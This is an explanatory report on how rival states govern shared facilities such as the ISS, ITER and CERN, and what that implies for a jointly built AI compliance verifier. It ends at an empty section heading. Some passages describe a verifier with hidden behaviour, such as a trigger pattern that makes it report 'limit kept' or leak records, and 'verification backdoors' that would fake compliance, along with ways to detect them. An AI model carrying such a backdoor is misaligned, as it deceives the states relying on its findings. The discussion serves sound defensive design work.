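# How rival powers govern shared technical facilities, and what this offers a jointly built AI verifier

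## The facilities and the proposal for a shared AI verifier

Since the early 1970s, governments that distrust one another, and in a few cases do not recognise one another, have built and run expensive technical facilities together. The best known is the International Space Station (ISS), which the United States and Russia operate with Canada, Japan and a group of European states. Others include a fusion reactor in southern France, an X-ray source in Jordan and a research institute outside Vienna that American and Soviet scientists set up during the Cold War. Each is based on a written bargain about votes, money, jobs, premises and technical secrets.

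If rival states agreed to limit what they do with artificial intelligence (AI), each would want proof that the others were complying. One proposed tool is an AI verifier, which is an AI system, including its software and hardware, that checks whether states keep an agreement and whose findings rival states are meant to trust. Rivals might have to build it jointly, and these bargains over older shared facilities are the closest precedent.

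### The facilities

The ISS is a crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit. It began during the Cold War, in 1984, when President Ronald Reagan directed NASA, the US space agency, to build a station and invited "friends and allies" to take part. A first agreement followed in 1988, without the Soviet Union. The partners invited Russia in December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia accepted within eleven days. The present agreement dates from 1998 and is included as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). It has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that acts as one partner. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, announced that Russia and the United States would keep the station running through 2030, according to The Moscow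 Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). A year earlier he had spoken of running it until 2028.

China has never been an ISS partner, and since 2021 it has operated its own station. Under the ISS agreement, a state outside the partnership may use a partner's laboratory module only if all the partners consent. The ISS is therefore a precedent for American cooperation with Russia, but it is little evidence of how the United States and China would cooperate.

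ITER, an experimental fusion reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in France, is the case that has all three. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. It is still under construction. Crews began lowering the nine modules of its core into place in April 2025 and installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the current schedule, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, an exception that Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with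 Russia* (2026) presented as a dilemma for Brussels.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva in 1954, shows how a treaty organisation handles a powerful outsider, in this case Russia, rather than how rivals govern a laboratory as fellow members. Russia was an observer, so it could attend the governing council but not vote, and it contributed to experiments under a separate cooperation agreement. Accounts often wrongly describe it as a member that CERN expelled in 2022. CERN's member states did take measures against Russia that year, after the invasion of Ukraine, but the cooperation agreement stayed in force. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice at least six months before the end. CERN (2023) announced the decision to let the agreement lapse only in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30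 November 2024.

SESAME, at Allan in Jordan, is a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays that researchers use to examine materials and biological samples. The project started under UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and became an independent intergovernmental organisation in 2004, as EPS News recorded. It has had users since 2017. CERN lists eight full members: Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye. Israel National News noted that Iran and Israel have no diplomatic relations, nor do Cyprus and Türkiye, and that SESAME's 17 observers included China, the United States and the European Union. Bahrain, which the CERN Courier (2003) named among nine founder members, is no longer on the list of members. CERN called Iraq the first associate member, a status short of full membership, while SESAME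 called Germany the first.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the oldest of the East-West ventures. Scientific bodies from twelve countries, led by the American and Soviet academies of sciences, founded it in 1972 at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. Its researchers build mathematical models of problems that cross borders, such as energy supply and pollution. It has no large machine to share, which makes it a useful comparison for a project whose main product would be software.

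The last two facilities are science centres. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, so they set up centres to fund civilian research by those scientists. In 1992, the United States, Japan, the European Communities and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to create a sister centre in Kyiv.

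| Facility | Founded | Rival parties | Legal form | Site | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 1998 (present agreement) | United States and Russia; China absent | Partnership of agencies, no joint organisation | Low Earth orbit | In operation; flights to wind down in late 2030 |
| ITER | 2006 (agreement signed) | China, Russia, the United States, the EU through Euratom | Treaty organisation | Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, France | Under construction; seven of nine core modules in place |
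| CERN | 1954 | Russia, as observer only | Treaty organisation | Near Geneva, on the Swiss-French border | In operation; cooperation with Russia ended in November 2024 |
| SESAME | 2004 (as an independent organisation) | Iran and Israel; Cyprus and Türkiye | Intergovernmental organisation on CERN's model | Allan, Jordan | In operation |
| IIASA | 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, through their academies | Institute whose members are scientific bodies | Laxenburg, Austria | In operation |
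| Moscow science centre | 1992 (agreement signed) | United States and Russia | Intergovernmental organisation | Moscow, later Kazakhstan | Russia left in 2015 |
| Kyiv science centre | 1993 (agreement signed) | United States and Ukraine, a former Soviet republic | Intergovernmental organisation | Kyiv, Ukraine | Still based in Kyiv |

### Legal forms

A treaty organisation is a legal person separate from the states that created it. Article 5 of the ITER Agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), allows the ITER Organization to conclude agreements with states. It can also sign contracts, own property, obtain licences and go to court on the territory of every member. A manufacturer in Japan or Russia can therefore contract with one body in France instead of seven governments. The parties wanted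 this capacity early, and the Commission's decision allowed the organisation, in provisional form, to hire staff and make contracts inside the European Community while they were still completing ratification.

CERN has the same form. SESAME took its organisational structure from CERN, and Herwig Schopper, a former CERN director-general, suggested starting SESAME under UNESCO, as CERN had started.

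The ISS, by contrast, has no organization of its own that could own a module, employ an astronaut or answer a lawsuit. The partners act through their national agencies (the European Space Agency for the European governments) under three layers of legal texts. The agreement among the governments is at the top. Four memoranda of understanding come next, each between NASA and one other partner's agency or, for Japan, its government. Detailed implementing arrangements come last. If the texts conflict, the higher one always prevails. NASA is a party to all four memoranda, which fits the agreement's grant to the United States of a "lead role" in overall management.

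Ownership of the ISS is divided the same way. Each partner registers and owns the elements it provides, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. Legally, the ISS is a set of connected national properties with rules for sharing their use. A segment is the part of a facility that one partner builds, owns and controls.

IIASA's members are national academies or comparable scientific bodies, not states. Each member pays a subscription and sends a representative to the council. This allowed American and Soviet scientists to run an institute together without a treaty between their governments. Such an institute is easier to start than a treaty organization, but also easier to leave, since a government that loses interest can cut off its academy's money without breaking any promise to another state.

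The choice of form determines who would issue a verifier's findings. An organisation built like ITER could declare on its own authority that a member had broken a limit. A partnership built like the ISS could not, so the finding would have to come from one partner, whom the accused would call biased, or from all the partners together, including the accused.

### What an AI verifier would do

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Under some agreements, every state is both. Spying and satellite images can show a rival roughly how many data centres a country has and how much electricity they use, but they don't give it a reliable view of the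 computations inside. The rival needs the Prover's cooperation to check those, and the records that would prove compliance may also expose the Prover's military and commercial secrets. The paper calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff.

An AI verifier is meant to ease that conflict. Suppose two states agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a single AI model. Devices in every large data centre log which chips ran, for how long and on what job. They send the encrypted logs to a sealed enclosure that both states have inspected and neither can open alone. Inside, an AI system reads the logs and works out the size of each training run. The only information that leaves the enclosure is whether each state kept to the limit.

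Part of this is arithmetic. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, work at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days, they perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit. But if a second run of the same size at another site is really a continuation of the first, training the model has taken about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and the state has cheated. The second case is plausible. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will be able to split training across distant data centres with very little loss of efficiency. To catch such a split, the verifier would have to compare code, data and timing from several places and judge whether two jobs belong together. A simple counter could not make that judgement, which is the case for using an AI system.

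Researchers have published designs for joint AI projects, but no group of states has started to build a verifier of this kind. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The two main parts of one scheme they describe are special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a "mutually verified data center" that can process confidential material without revealing it. The sealed enclosure in the example is a small version of the second part. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, rating verifiability as very limited today and still limited after those five years. Using an AI system to make the judgements inside the enclosure would add another difficulty, because nobody can yet work out a large model's dispositions from its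 code the way an engineer can work out what a circuit does from its diagram.

### Why rivals might build one together

A verifier built by one state, or one of its companies, would be quicker to produce than a joint one, but it could contain hidden behaviour. This is conduct built or trained into a system that appears only under certain conditions and escapes ordinary testing. For example, the verifier could return "limit kept" whenever a particular pattern appeared in the logs of the country that made it, or leak the other side's records through some detail in its output. The buyer might run ten thousand tests and never hit the trigger. Even with a verifier that had no hidden behaviour, a state caught cheating could blame the maker.

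Joint development is one way around this. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that parties are more likely to trust a verification mechanism, and therefore use it, if they develop it together. They think cooperation should start as far down the technical stack as possible, because the results of a sound program cannot be trusted if the chip running it has been tampered with. They add that a jointly designed mechanism is more likely to work with each side's existing equipment.

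The same paper contains the main objection, which is that engineers who help build a verifier could also plant something in it. Bucknall and colleagues warn of "verification backdoors" that would let a state fake compliance. They suggest working in the open, with published code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. That seems right for the software, but it is harder for the hardware, where they acknowledge that joint work could require deep knowledge of chips that states regard as sensitive. Joint development therefore lets each side inspect the verifier for itself but doesn't guarantee that it is free of backdoors, and the value of the inspection depends on how much each side is allowed to see.

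Rival states have sometimes shared the instruments of verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear testing. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed state could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Both sides had examined these tools, which is close to what a shared AI verifier would require. But aircraft and cameras are simpler than an AI system, and neither scheme required a permanent laboratory with a joint staff and budget.

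The ISS and ITER did require lasting institutions, though for another reason. Bucknall and colleagues cite both as cases of rivals pooling money and skill for something too costly or difficult to do alone, and they add that ITER is nine years behind schedule. The United States and China might well each be able to build a verifier alone, but neither could build one alone that the other would trust. Bucknall and colleagues also rate joint research on verification as less challenging than joint AI infrastructure, partly because shared infrastructure is open to misuse and may expose national systems. A verifier would start as joint research but become shared infrastructure once it was in daily use.

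## How decisions are made when members disagree

On the ISS and at ITER, members must first seek consensus, which means a proposal passes without a formal vote if nobody objects. Unanimity is stricter because every member must vote in favour, so each holds a veto. If a member objects on the ISS, an American chair may then decide, though the decision has limited force. At ITER, an objection leads to a vote, except on the largest questions, where one refusal is enough to stop a proposal. CERN makes most decisions by majority, with one vote for each member state.

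### The ISS: a chair with limited power

Under the main ISS agreement, as published by the Government of Canada, consensus is only "the goal". The procedure for when consensus fails is in the memoranda between NASA and each of the other partners. Article 8 of NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in January 1998, provides for a Multilateral Coordination Board to oversee the station's operation and use. NASA chairs the board, and each partner's agency has a seat on it.

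Suppose NASA wants to change the schedule of supply flights and Russia objects. A panel with one member from each agency tries to settle the matter, and it can act only by consensus. If it fails, the question goes to the board, which also seeks consensus. If the board finds none "within the time required", a period that Article 8 does not define, the chair may decide alone. Russia can then contest the decision. Officials appointed by the heads of the two agencies try to resolve the dispute first, then the heads themselves, then the governments under the main agreement.

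Russia need not carry out the disputed decision on its own segment while the dispute lasts. But a later clause, Article 18.5, provides that disputes do not suspend decisions unless the two agencies agree otherwise. The clauses are hard to reconcile, but the most natural reading is that NASA and the others may go ahead on their own modules while Russia holds back on its own.

The chair has no power over issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic", including those with a political aspect. Only the dispute procedure applies to them. One of the memorandum's two examples is a proposal to let an outsider use a laboratory, which requires every partner's agreement. The other is whether a planned use of a module is peaceful, which the partner that supplied the module decides for itself. Article 8 does not specify who decides whether an issue is political, so a partner that dislikes a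 technical ruling has a reason to call the issue political.

Article 7 sets a separate procedure for design questions. A control board chaired by NASA decides the station's technical requirements, its layout and the connections between modules. Russia can appeal the chair's ruling to a committee with two co-chairs, one from each agency, who must decide jointly. Until they agree, Russia need not apply the ruling to its own modules, and NASA may apply it to American ones. If a design question concerns only a Russian module and the agreed programme documents do not cover it, Russia decides alone.

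These rules suit a station made of separately owned parts, where each partner can often act alone without stopping the others. But the parts still depend on one another. Russia agreed to supply much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, so a NASA decision that relied on Russian engines would achieve little if Russia declined to fire them.

The right to hold back would be a serious weakness in an AI verifier. If the chair ordered a security fix for the logging devices in every data centre, a state that objected could leave its own devices unfixed until the dispute ended, and a state that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to object. The chair also could not settle accusations of cheating, because they would be highly political.

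### The Tito flight

The partners tested these rules in 2001, when Russia's space agency, then called Rosaviakosmos, planned to fly Dennis Tito, an American businessman who was paying $20 million, to the station on a Soyuz spacecraft. From January, the other four partners objected that Tito had not completed the training that draft crew guidelines called for, that the crew would be too busy the week of his visit to have an amateur on board, and that nobody had dealt adequately with legal and administrative issues, including liability. The coordination board listed these objections in a decision paper attached to ESA's *International Space Station partners grant flight exemption for Dennis Tito* (2001).

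Three months of meetings followed. On 20 April, eight days before the launch date, Rosaviakosmos asked the board for an exemption. The chair, Michael Hawes of NASA, referred the request to the panel that handles crew matters. The board met on 23 and 24 April and granted the exemption unanimously.

The conditions required Rosaviakosmos and Tito to accept extra safety training on board, terms on liability and limited access to the non-Russian modules. The crew panel had to finish its criteria for all types of crew, including amateurs, by June, and the partners agreed not to propose another such passenger until they had adopted those criteria.

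ESA concluded that the decision procedures had "worked well". *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito* (Brown, 2001) gave a less flattering account. Brown wrote that NASA had "no options" left, and Hawes called the outcome a good solution "given all the realities". NASA postponed tests of the station's new robot arm and any major maintenance until the visitors had gone, and it did not charge Russia or Tito for the disruption.

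Brown's version fits the rules better. Formally, Hawes could have refused the request, and three other partners shared NASA's doubts. But the rocket and the spacecraft were Russian, and the Soyuz was also due to replace the station's escape craft, so cancelling the flight would have hurt everyone. Russia could also have argued that it need not enforce a ban in its own modules, where Tito would spend most of his time. The settlement set different terms depending on who owned the modules. Tito could move about the Russian end of the station, but a member of the station's crew had to escort him in the two American modules.

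Through the procedure, the objectors won safeguards for the flight and a common rule for later ones, neither of which Russia had offered at the outset. They could not stop Russia from going ahead, because it owned the means to act alone and was willing to use them.

### ITER: vetoes on some questions, votes on others

ITER's governing council meets at least twice a year. Each member may send up to four representatives, who present a single position. Article 6 of the founding agreement, in the version annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), lists 26 powers of the council and requires unanimity for 12 of them. The members decide the rest by consensus or, if they cannot reach it, by a vote weighted roughly in proportion to each member's contribution.

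| What a decision needs | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Choice of director-general; staff and resource regulations; management structure and staff numbers; total budget; changes in cost shares; cooperation with outsiders; new members; amendments to propose to governments; loans; policy on peaceful use and export control; compensation; waivers of immunity; the voting system itself |
| Consensus, or failing that a weighted vote | Senior staff below the director-general; annual programme and budget; accounts; technical documents; rules on intellectual property; land; auditors and management assessor |
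| Consent of the members concerned as well | Moving the supply of components from one member to another; field teams on a member's territory |
| Consent of Euratom, the host party, as well | Public health, safety, licensing and environmental protection |

The division is clearest with money. A majority can adopt the budget for a single year, but it cannot raise the total for a phase of the project or change any member's share of the cost. A member can therefore be outvoted on the pace of spending without its total contribution increasing.

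Euratom's consent matters because ITER is a nuclear installation under French law, and French regulators can hold up work whatever the council wants. They can also speed it up, as in 2026, when the French nuclear safety authority agreed to exempt the reactor's vacuum vessel from certain European rules on pressure equipment, which Nuclear Engineering International expected to save time and money.

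The agreement requires the votes to reflect contributions but leaves the numbers to the council's rules of procedure. The seven parties attached a draft of those rules to the April 2006 final report of their negotiations, which is included in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). Under the draft, Euratom has three votes during construction and each of the other six members has one, and a proposal needs six of the nine votes to pass. Once the reactor is running, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States have three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia have two each. A proposal then needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members.

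These voting weights only loosely match what each member contributes to construction. Europe pays 5/11 of the cost, or about 45 per cent, and each of the others pays 1/11. If votes matched those shares exactly, Europe would have five votes and the others one each.

At a simple majority, a proposal would need six of the 11 votes. Europe, with five votes, could pass anything with one ally, while the other six members could pass a proposal against Europe only if they all voted together. At two thirds, a proposal would need eight votes. Europe would then need three allies, but it could block any proposal on its own because the other members would have only six votes between them.

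| Voting rule | Votes needed | Allies Europe needs to pass a proposal | Can the others pass one without Europe? | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, simple majority | 6 of 11 | One | Yes, if all six agree | Europe and one other; all six others |
| Illustration, two thirds | 8 of 11 | Three | No | Europe alone; any four others |
| ITER draft, construction | 6 of 9 | Three | Yes, if all six agree | Europe and one other; any four others |
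| ITER draft, operation | 11 of 20, from four members | Three | Yes, if any five agree | Europe and two others; any four others |

The negotiators gave Europe a third of the votes on construction, although it bore 45 per cent of the cost. Because decisions required two thirds of the votes, this removed the veto Europe would have had if votes had matched contributions. The European Commission described the aim as respecting contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member".

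Under the draft, Europe, India, Japan and South Korea could pass a proposal during construction even if the United States, China and Russia all opposed it, because the four would have the six votes needed. They could also do so during operation, when they would have 13 votes. The three opposing governments would probably not have accepted such a rule for anything they regarded as vital, and they did not have to, because a long list of questions requires unanimity.

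### CERN: one state, one vote

At CERN, a member state's payments don't affect its vote unless it falls so far behind that it loses the vote. The majority required depends on the decision. The council's rules, adopted in June 2023, bring together the thresholds set by CERN's founding Convention (CERN, 2023). Admitting a new member or amending the Convention requires unanimity. Two thirds of all member states must agree to start a new programme of activities, appoint or dismiss the director-general, set the scale of contributions, or expel a member that breaks its obligations. The annual budget requires two thirds of the states present and voting. Other decisions require a simple majority of those voting, unless the Convention or its financial protocol sets a higher threshold.

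Whether a majority is counted from all members or only from those voting can decide a close question. If four states abstain in a council of 24, two thirds of all members is still 16 votes, so each abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Two thirds of the 20 states voting is 14, and a simple majority of them is 11. A government that doesn't want to oppose a budget openly can abstain and let it pass, but abstaining doesn't help a new programme pass, because that needs two thirds of all members.

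The council may require consensus instead of a majority vote for a major decision "to secure strong political support", and it has done so when admitting associate members. Although its voting rules are well tested, it prefers not to outvote its members on questions that will need their backing for years.

Partners outside the membership have no such protection. Cooperation agreements and observer status both depend on a two-thirds vote of the member states, and Russia, as an observer, had no vote on either. A rival state would be unlikely to accept that position in a body that judged its compliance with a treaty.

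### Why votes cannot settle a dispute between two equals

If the United States and China built a verifier as its only two members, with equal votes, none of these voting systems would help them settle a disagreement. Any threshold above half, whether 51 per cent or 90, would require both to agree.

A vote between two parties either puts one of them in charge or requires both to agree, even if their votes have unequal weights. With a split of 60 to 40 and a threshold of 51 per cent, the larger party wins every vote. If the threshold rises to 61 per cent, both have a veto. The exception is a threshold of exactly one half for equal parties, which would be worse because each could pass its own proposal and the two could contradict each other. On the ISS, NASA's chair can rule alone on the control board, but the two heads of the appeals committee must agree.

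More members would make majorities possible. Suppose the two rivals had four votes each and five other states had one each. A majority would be seven of 13, so either rival could win by persuading three of the five. That would break the deadlock, but it would also let the smaller states decide the outcome. The rivals would fight over which states to admit, and later put pressure on those admitted.

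By December 2003, the six parties remaining in the talks to found ITER were evenly split over whether to build it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. According to ITER's own account, each camp tried to win over at least one member of the other. By the same account, a 4-to-2 result might have worked in politics but "was not desirable for ITER". Ministers meeting at Reston declared both sites excellent and asked for more study.

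The stand-off ended in June 2005, when Japan gave up the site. In return, according to the European Commission, Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share of the cost would justify. Europe also agreed to let Japanese suppliers take over part of its own work, worth about a tenth of the construction cost. Europe and Japan each put a further €339 million into joint research in Japan.

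The loser could be compensated because a large construction project has plenty of contracts and jobs to share out. Rivals could probably strike similar bargains over a verifier's location, budget or senior posts. A finding that one of them had broken a limit is harder to trade. If the accused could get it dropped by offering a contract or a job, nobody would have much reason to trust later findings.

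An outside arbiter could also resolve disagreements, but ITER's agreement does not impose one. Members in a dispute may use mediation or another procedure they agree on, so they still need to agree. Two equal rivals would therefore have to make most of their decisions in advance, while they were still willing to sign, by fixing how the verifier reaches a finding and what follows from it.

### What agreement among all has cost ITER

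Two equal parties can each veto the other's proposals, so it matters how much harm vetoes do. ITER offers the best evidence of this harm, although the evidence is somewhat indirect.

The ITER council must agree unanimously on the total budget and the first full project plan. In November 2009 its members were due to confirm the project's cost, schedule and design. Instead, they asked the staff to review the risks again and report back in three months because they feared that 2018 was too optimistic a date for the reactor, according to Physics Today's *ITER council delays project* (2009). Their doubts were sound, as five years later many people involved thought 2023 more realistic.

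The harshest criticism came from the 2013 management assessment, one of the independent reviews that the agreement requires every two years. The reviewers, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", in a summary quoted in Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They described the leadership as weak and lacking urgency, criticised the absence of a reliable schedule and made 11 recommendations, including the appointment of a new director-general. They also urged the council to behave like a board of directors and take action.

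Bernard Bigot became director-general in March 2015. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, a comment first published in *Nature*, he wrote that the assessment had called decision-making inside the ITER Organization "ill-defined and poorly implemented". He thought the main problem was that nobody had clear authority over the whole project. Each member supplies its parts through its own procurement office, called a domestic agency, which is legally independent of the central organisation. For example, Europe was to make seven of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two, with different manufacturing methods and tolerances, and any change to one component could force changes to others. The exchanges between the central organisation, the members and their suppliers were almost endless and had already cost tens of millions of euros.

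*ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, the abstract of a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, said that any domestic agency could "effectively block" a decision by the director-general and that there was no effective way to arbitrate between them.

None of this shows that the council's unanimity rule caused the delays. The agencies that controlled the parts held the informal vetoes that Bigot and the talk described, and they would have held them even if the council had decided everything by majority. The formal rule probably did make the problems slower to correct, because replacing the director-general and changing the main management structure both required every member's agreement. The choice of director-general was also part of the bargain over the site. The members let Japan name the first one and later let it name the second, whom the reviewers wanted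 replaced. An Indian team had raised many of the same management problems in 2011, but the council did not order a general reform until February 2014.

The need for unanimity did not stop the ITER council from approving reforms in response to every recommendation at an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014. ITER (2014) reported that the vote was unanimous. Bigot accepted the job of director-general on condition that it carried full authority over the project. The heads of the central team and the domestic agencies then began meeting at least once a month, as a new executive board, to settle disputes. Bigot also asked for a reserve fund so that the director-general could pay for urgent changes without waiting for the members to argue over the cost. The seven governments kept their vetoes over the largest questions but gave the director-general more of the daily decisions.

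The argument for keeping those vetoes is that an outvoted member can still withhold parts or money. ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished components, and a majority cannot build a magnet that the responsible government has decided not to deliver. In 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the US Senate subcommittee that funded ITER, threatened to cut the entire $150 million that the administration had requested for the following year. Physics Today attributed the threat to poor management, not a lost vote, but a government that had been overruled in the council would have found her even harder to persuade. NASA and the Russian agency made a similar judgement in their memorandum, which said the space station would be run most successfully when the partners reached consensus and considered those affected by a decision.

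ITER's recent record also counts against blaming unanimity alone. The agreement's decision rule is the same as it was in 2013. In November 2025, representatives of all seven members, including Russia and the United States, met at the site in France. ITER (2025) described the project as on schedule and on budget, though against a timetable much later than the original.

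## How members pay in equipment, barter and cash

ITER's members can withhold parts because they agreed to contribute mostly parts. An in-kind contribution is a share provided as equipment, services or staff instead of money. The ISS partners also contribute mainly hardware and services, and trade these with one another. CERN collects cash from its member states but has accepted equipment from non-member countries.

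### Why governments prefer to pay in kind

A government that builds a component spends the money at home. The United States has placed more than 1,000 ITER contracts with companies, universities and laboratories in 46 states and the District of Columbia, according to the ITER Organization's *Staffing and Financial Data*, part of its annual report for 2024. A member of Congress can defend that spending more easily than a cash payment to the ITER Organization in France.

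The work also teaches a country's industry how to make the parts. If fusion ever produces electricity commercially, companies that have built magnets or vacuum chambers for ITER will have an advantage. The ITER Organization presents a stronger domestic fusion industry as one of the benefits of taking part. Another benefit is that exchange rates do not change what a member owes, according to *What is the European contribution to ITER?* by Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share.

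Payment in kind also gives each member something the others need. The European Commission expected the division of components among all seven members to create "a high degree of interdependency". This interdependence protects each member against exclusion, since the others would lose its parts, but it also exposes each member to delays and political trouble among the other six.

### One component, from estimate to credit

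ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, is an example of how the accounting works. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. South Korea originally agreed to make two of them.

Before the members signed the treaty, an international design team estimated the value of the reactor's parts in a currency invented for the purpose, the ITER Unit of Account. One unit equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices. Manufacturing costs differ widely between countries, so the members needed a measure of a part's value that did not depend on where it was made. The director-general revises the euro conversion rate each year in line with European consumer prices. One unit was worth €1,975.41 in 2023 and €2,082.08 in 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025).

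The negotiators then divided the parts into about 90 packages and allocated them so that each member's packages added up to roughly its agreed share. They had first settled on 50 per cent for Europe and 10 per cent for each of the other six members, which makes 110 per cent, so they split the estimated cost into elevenths. The extra 10 per cent became a reserve, which the council can use only by unanimous decision.

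For each package, the ITER Organization signs a procurement arrangement with the member's domestic agency. It sets out the technical specifications, the management requirements and the package's value in units of account. The agency cannot start work without it. Once it is signed, the agency hires the manufacturers. South Korea's agency has signed more than 300 contracts with companies, universities and laboratories.

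As work proceeds, the agency reports milestones, which can include design reviews, factory tests and on-site tests in France. The ITER Organization checks each one and releases part of the credit, as its *2023 Financial Report* describes. At the end of 2024, for example, Russia had received 60 per cent of the credit for a large ring-shaped magnet that was in France awaiting a low-temperature test.

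The credit reflects the agreed value of a component, not what the member spends on it. Suppose a package is worth 10,000 units, or about €20.8 million at the 2024 rate. The member receives 10,000 units whether the manufacturer charges the domestic agency €35 million or €15 million, and in the second case it keeps the difference. The ITER Organization adjusts the value when it changes the design, but otherwise the member bears the risk of higher costs. This arrangement protects the other six members from one member's inefficiency, but it also gives each agency a reason to do no more than the specification requires, even where a little extra work would make the next member's job easier.

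South Korea made four of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors. In 2016 it agreed to take over two of them from Europe, and it made those two under a direct contract with the ITER Organization. It delivered its first sector in 2020 and its last in November 2024, and had received full credit for the work by the end of that year. Europe made the other five. The last reached the site in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing started, and was officially the last large component to be delivered, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

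### How much members have paid in parts and in cash

In 2006 the Commission expected more than 80 per cent of construction resources to come in kind. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, written when the members had signed only 25 procurement arrangements, put the figure at 90 per cent. The accounts now differ greatly from both figures.

| Member | Agreed share of construction | Cash paid by end of 2024 (€ million) | In-kind credit by end of 2024 (thousand units) | Share of all in-kind credit |
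|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (Euratom) | 45.5% | 2,361 | 657 | 36% |
| China | 9.1% | 505 | 190 | 11% |
| India | 9.1% | 496 | 185 | 10% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 441 | 358 | 20% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 493 | 174 | 10% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 475 | 133 | 7% |
| United States | 9.1% | 581 | 110 | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 5,351 | 1,807 | 100% |

At the 2024 rate, the in-kind credits were worth about €3.8 billion. Members had paid €5.35 billion in cash, almost three fifths of the recorded total. The cash share would be higher if older cash payments were adjusted for inflation. For 2024 alone, the ITER Organization recorded €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind.

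The members still pay in kind, however. Credit lags behind the work. By the end of 2024, the United States had finished making some of its vacuum pump units but had received no credit for that package. The accounts also exclude whatever a member spends above the agreed value, which may be a large amount. Cash pays for assembling the machine, for some packages that the members have handed to the ITER Organization, and for the central staff, whose salaries and benefits cost €190 million in 2024. These costs continue for as long as construction does. A project whose members plan to pay almost entirely in parts can therefore still need a great deal of money at the centre, and each delay adds to the amount.

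Japan's credit is more than twice its agreed share, probably because Europe let Japanese suppliers take over some of its work in the bargain over the site. Russia and the United States each have less credit than their agreed share, though this partly depends on which packages were due early. Russia was still sending equipment by truck in 2024, despite the war in Ukraine.

The cost shares will change once the reactor is running. Europe will then pay 34 per cent, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four members 10 per cent each.

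### Why several members make the same part

Six members made the superconducting cable for ITER's largest set of magnets, the D-shaped coils around the vacuum vessel, although one factory could have made it all. Japan supplied 25 per cent, South Korea 20.2 per cent, Russia 19.3 per cent, the United States 7.8 per cent, China 7.5 per cent and Europe the rest. They shipped the cable to two members, which wound it into coils. China and South Korea each make about half of the steel blocks that will shield the vessel from neutrons. Russia and Japan each supply eight of the 24 gyrotrons, the tubes that produce microwaves to heat the fuel, and India supplies two.

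This is an expensive way to build a machine, since each producer has to develop its own methods, test samples and train welders. The members accepted the expense because each wanted experience with the most valuable technologies. A country that supplied only cooling pipes would have learned little about building a fusion reactor of its own.

Duplication has also given ITER backup producers. South Korea could take on two of Europe's sectors because it was already making sectors itself. Europe later learned from the Korean sectors, and Fusion for Energy cited those lessons in a contract notice on TED, the European Union's public procurement journal, to justify extra measures against welding distortion.

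Duplication could also help inspectors check an AI verifier. If American and Chinese factories each built the device that logs a data centre's computations, inspectors could attach both devices to the same chips and compare the results. A disagreement would reveal a fault or a hidden function in at least one of them. Agreement would be less conclusive, because both devices might share a flawed design, but it would still be better evidence than matching results from two devices by the same manufacturer.

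### What the division of work has cost

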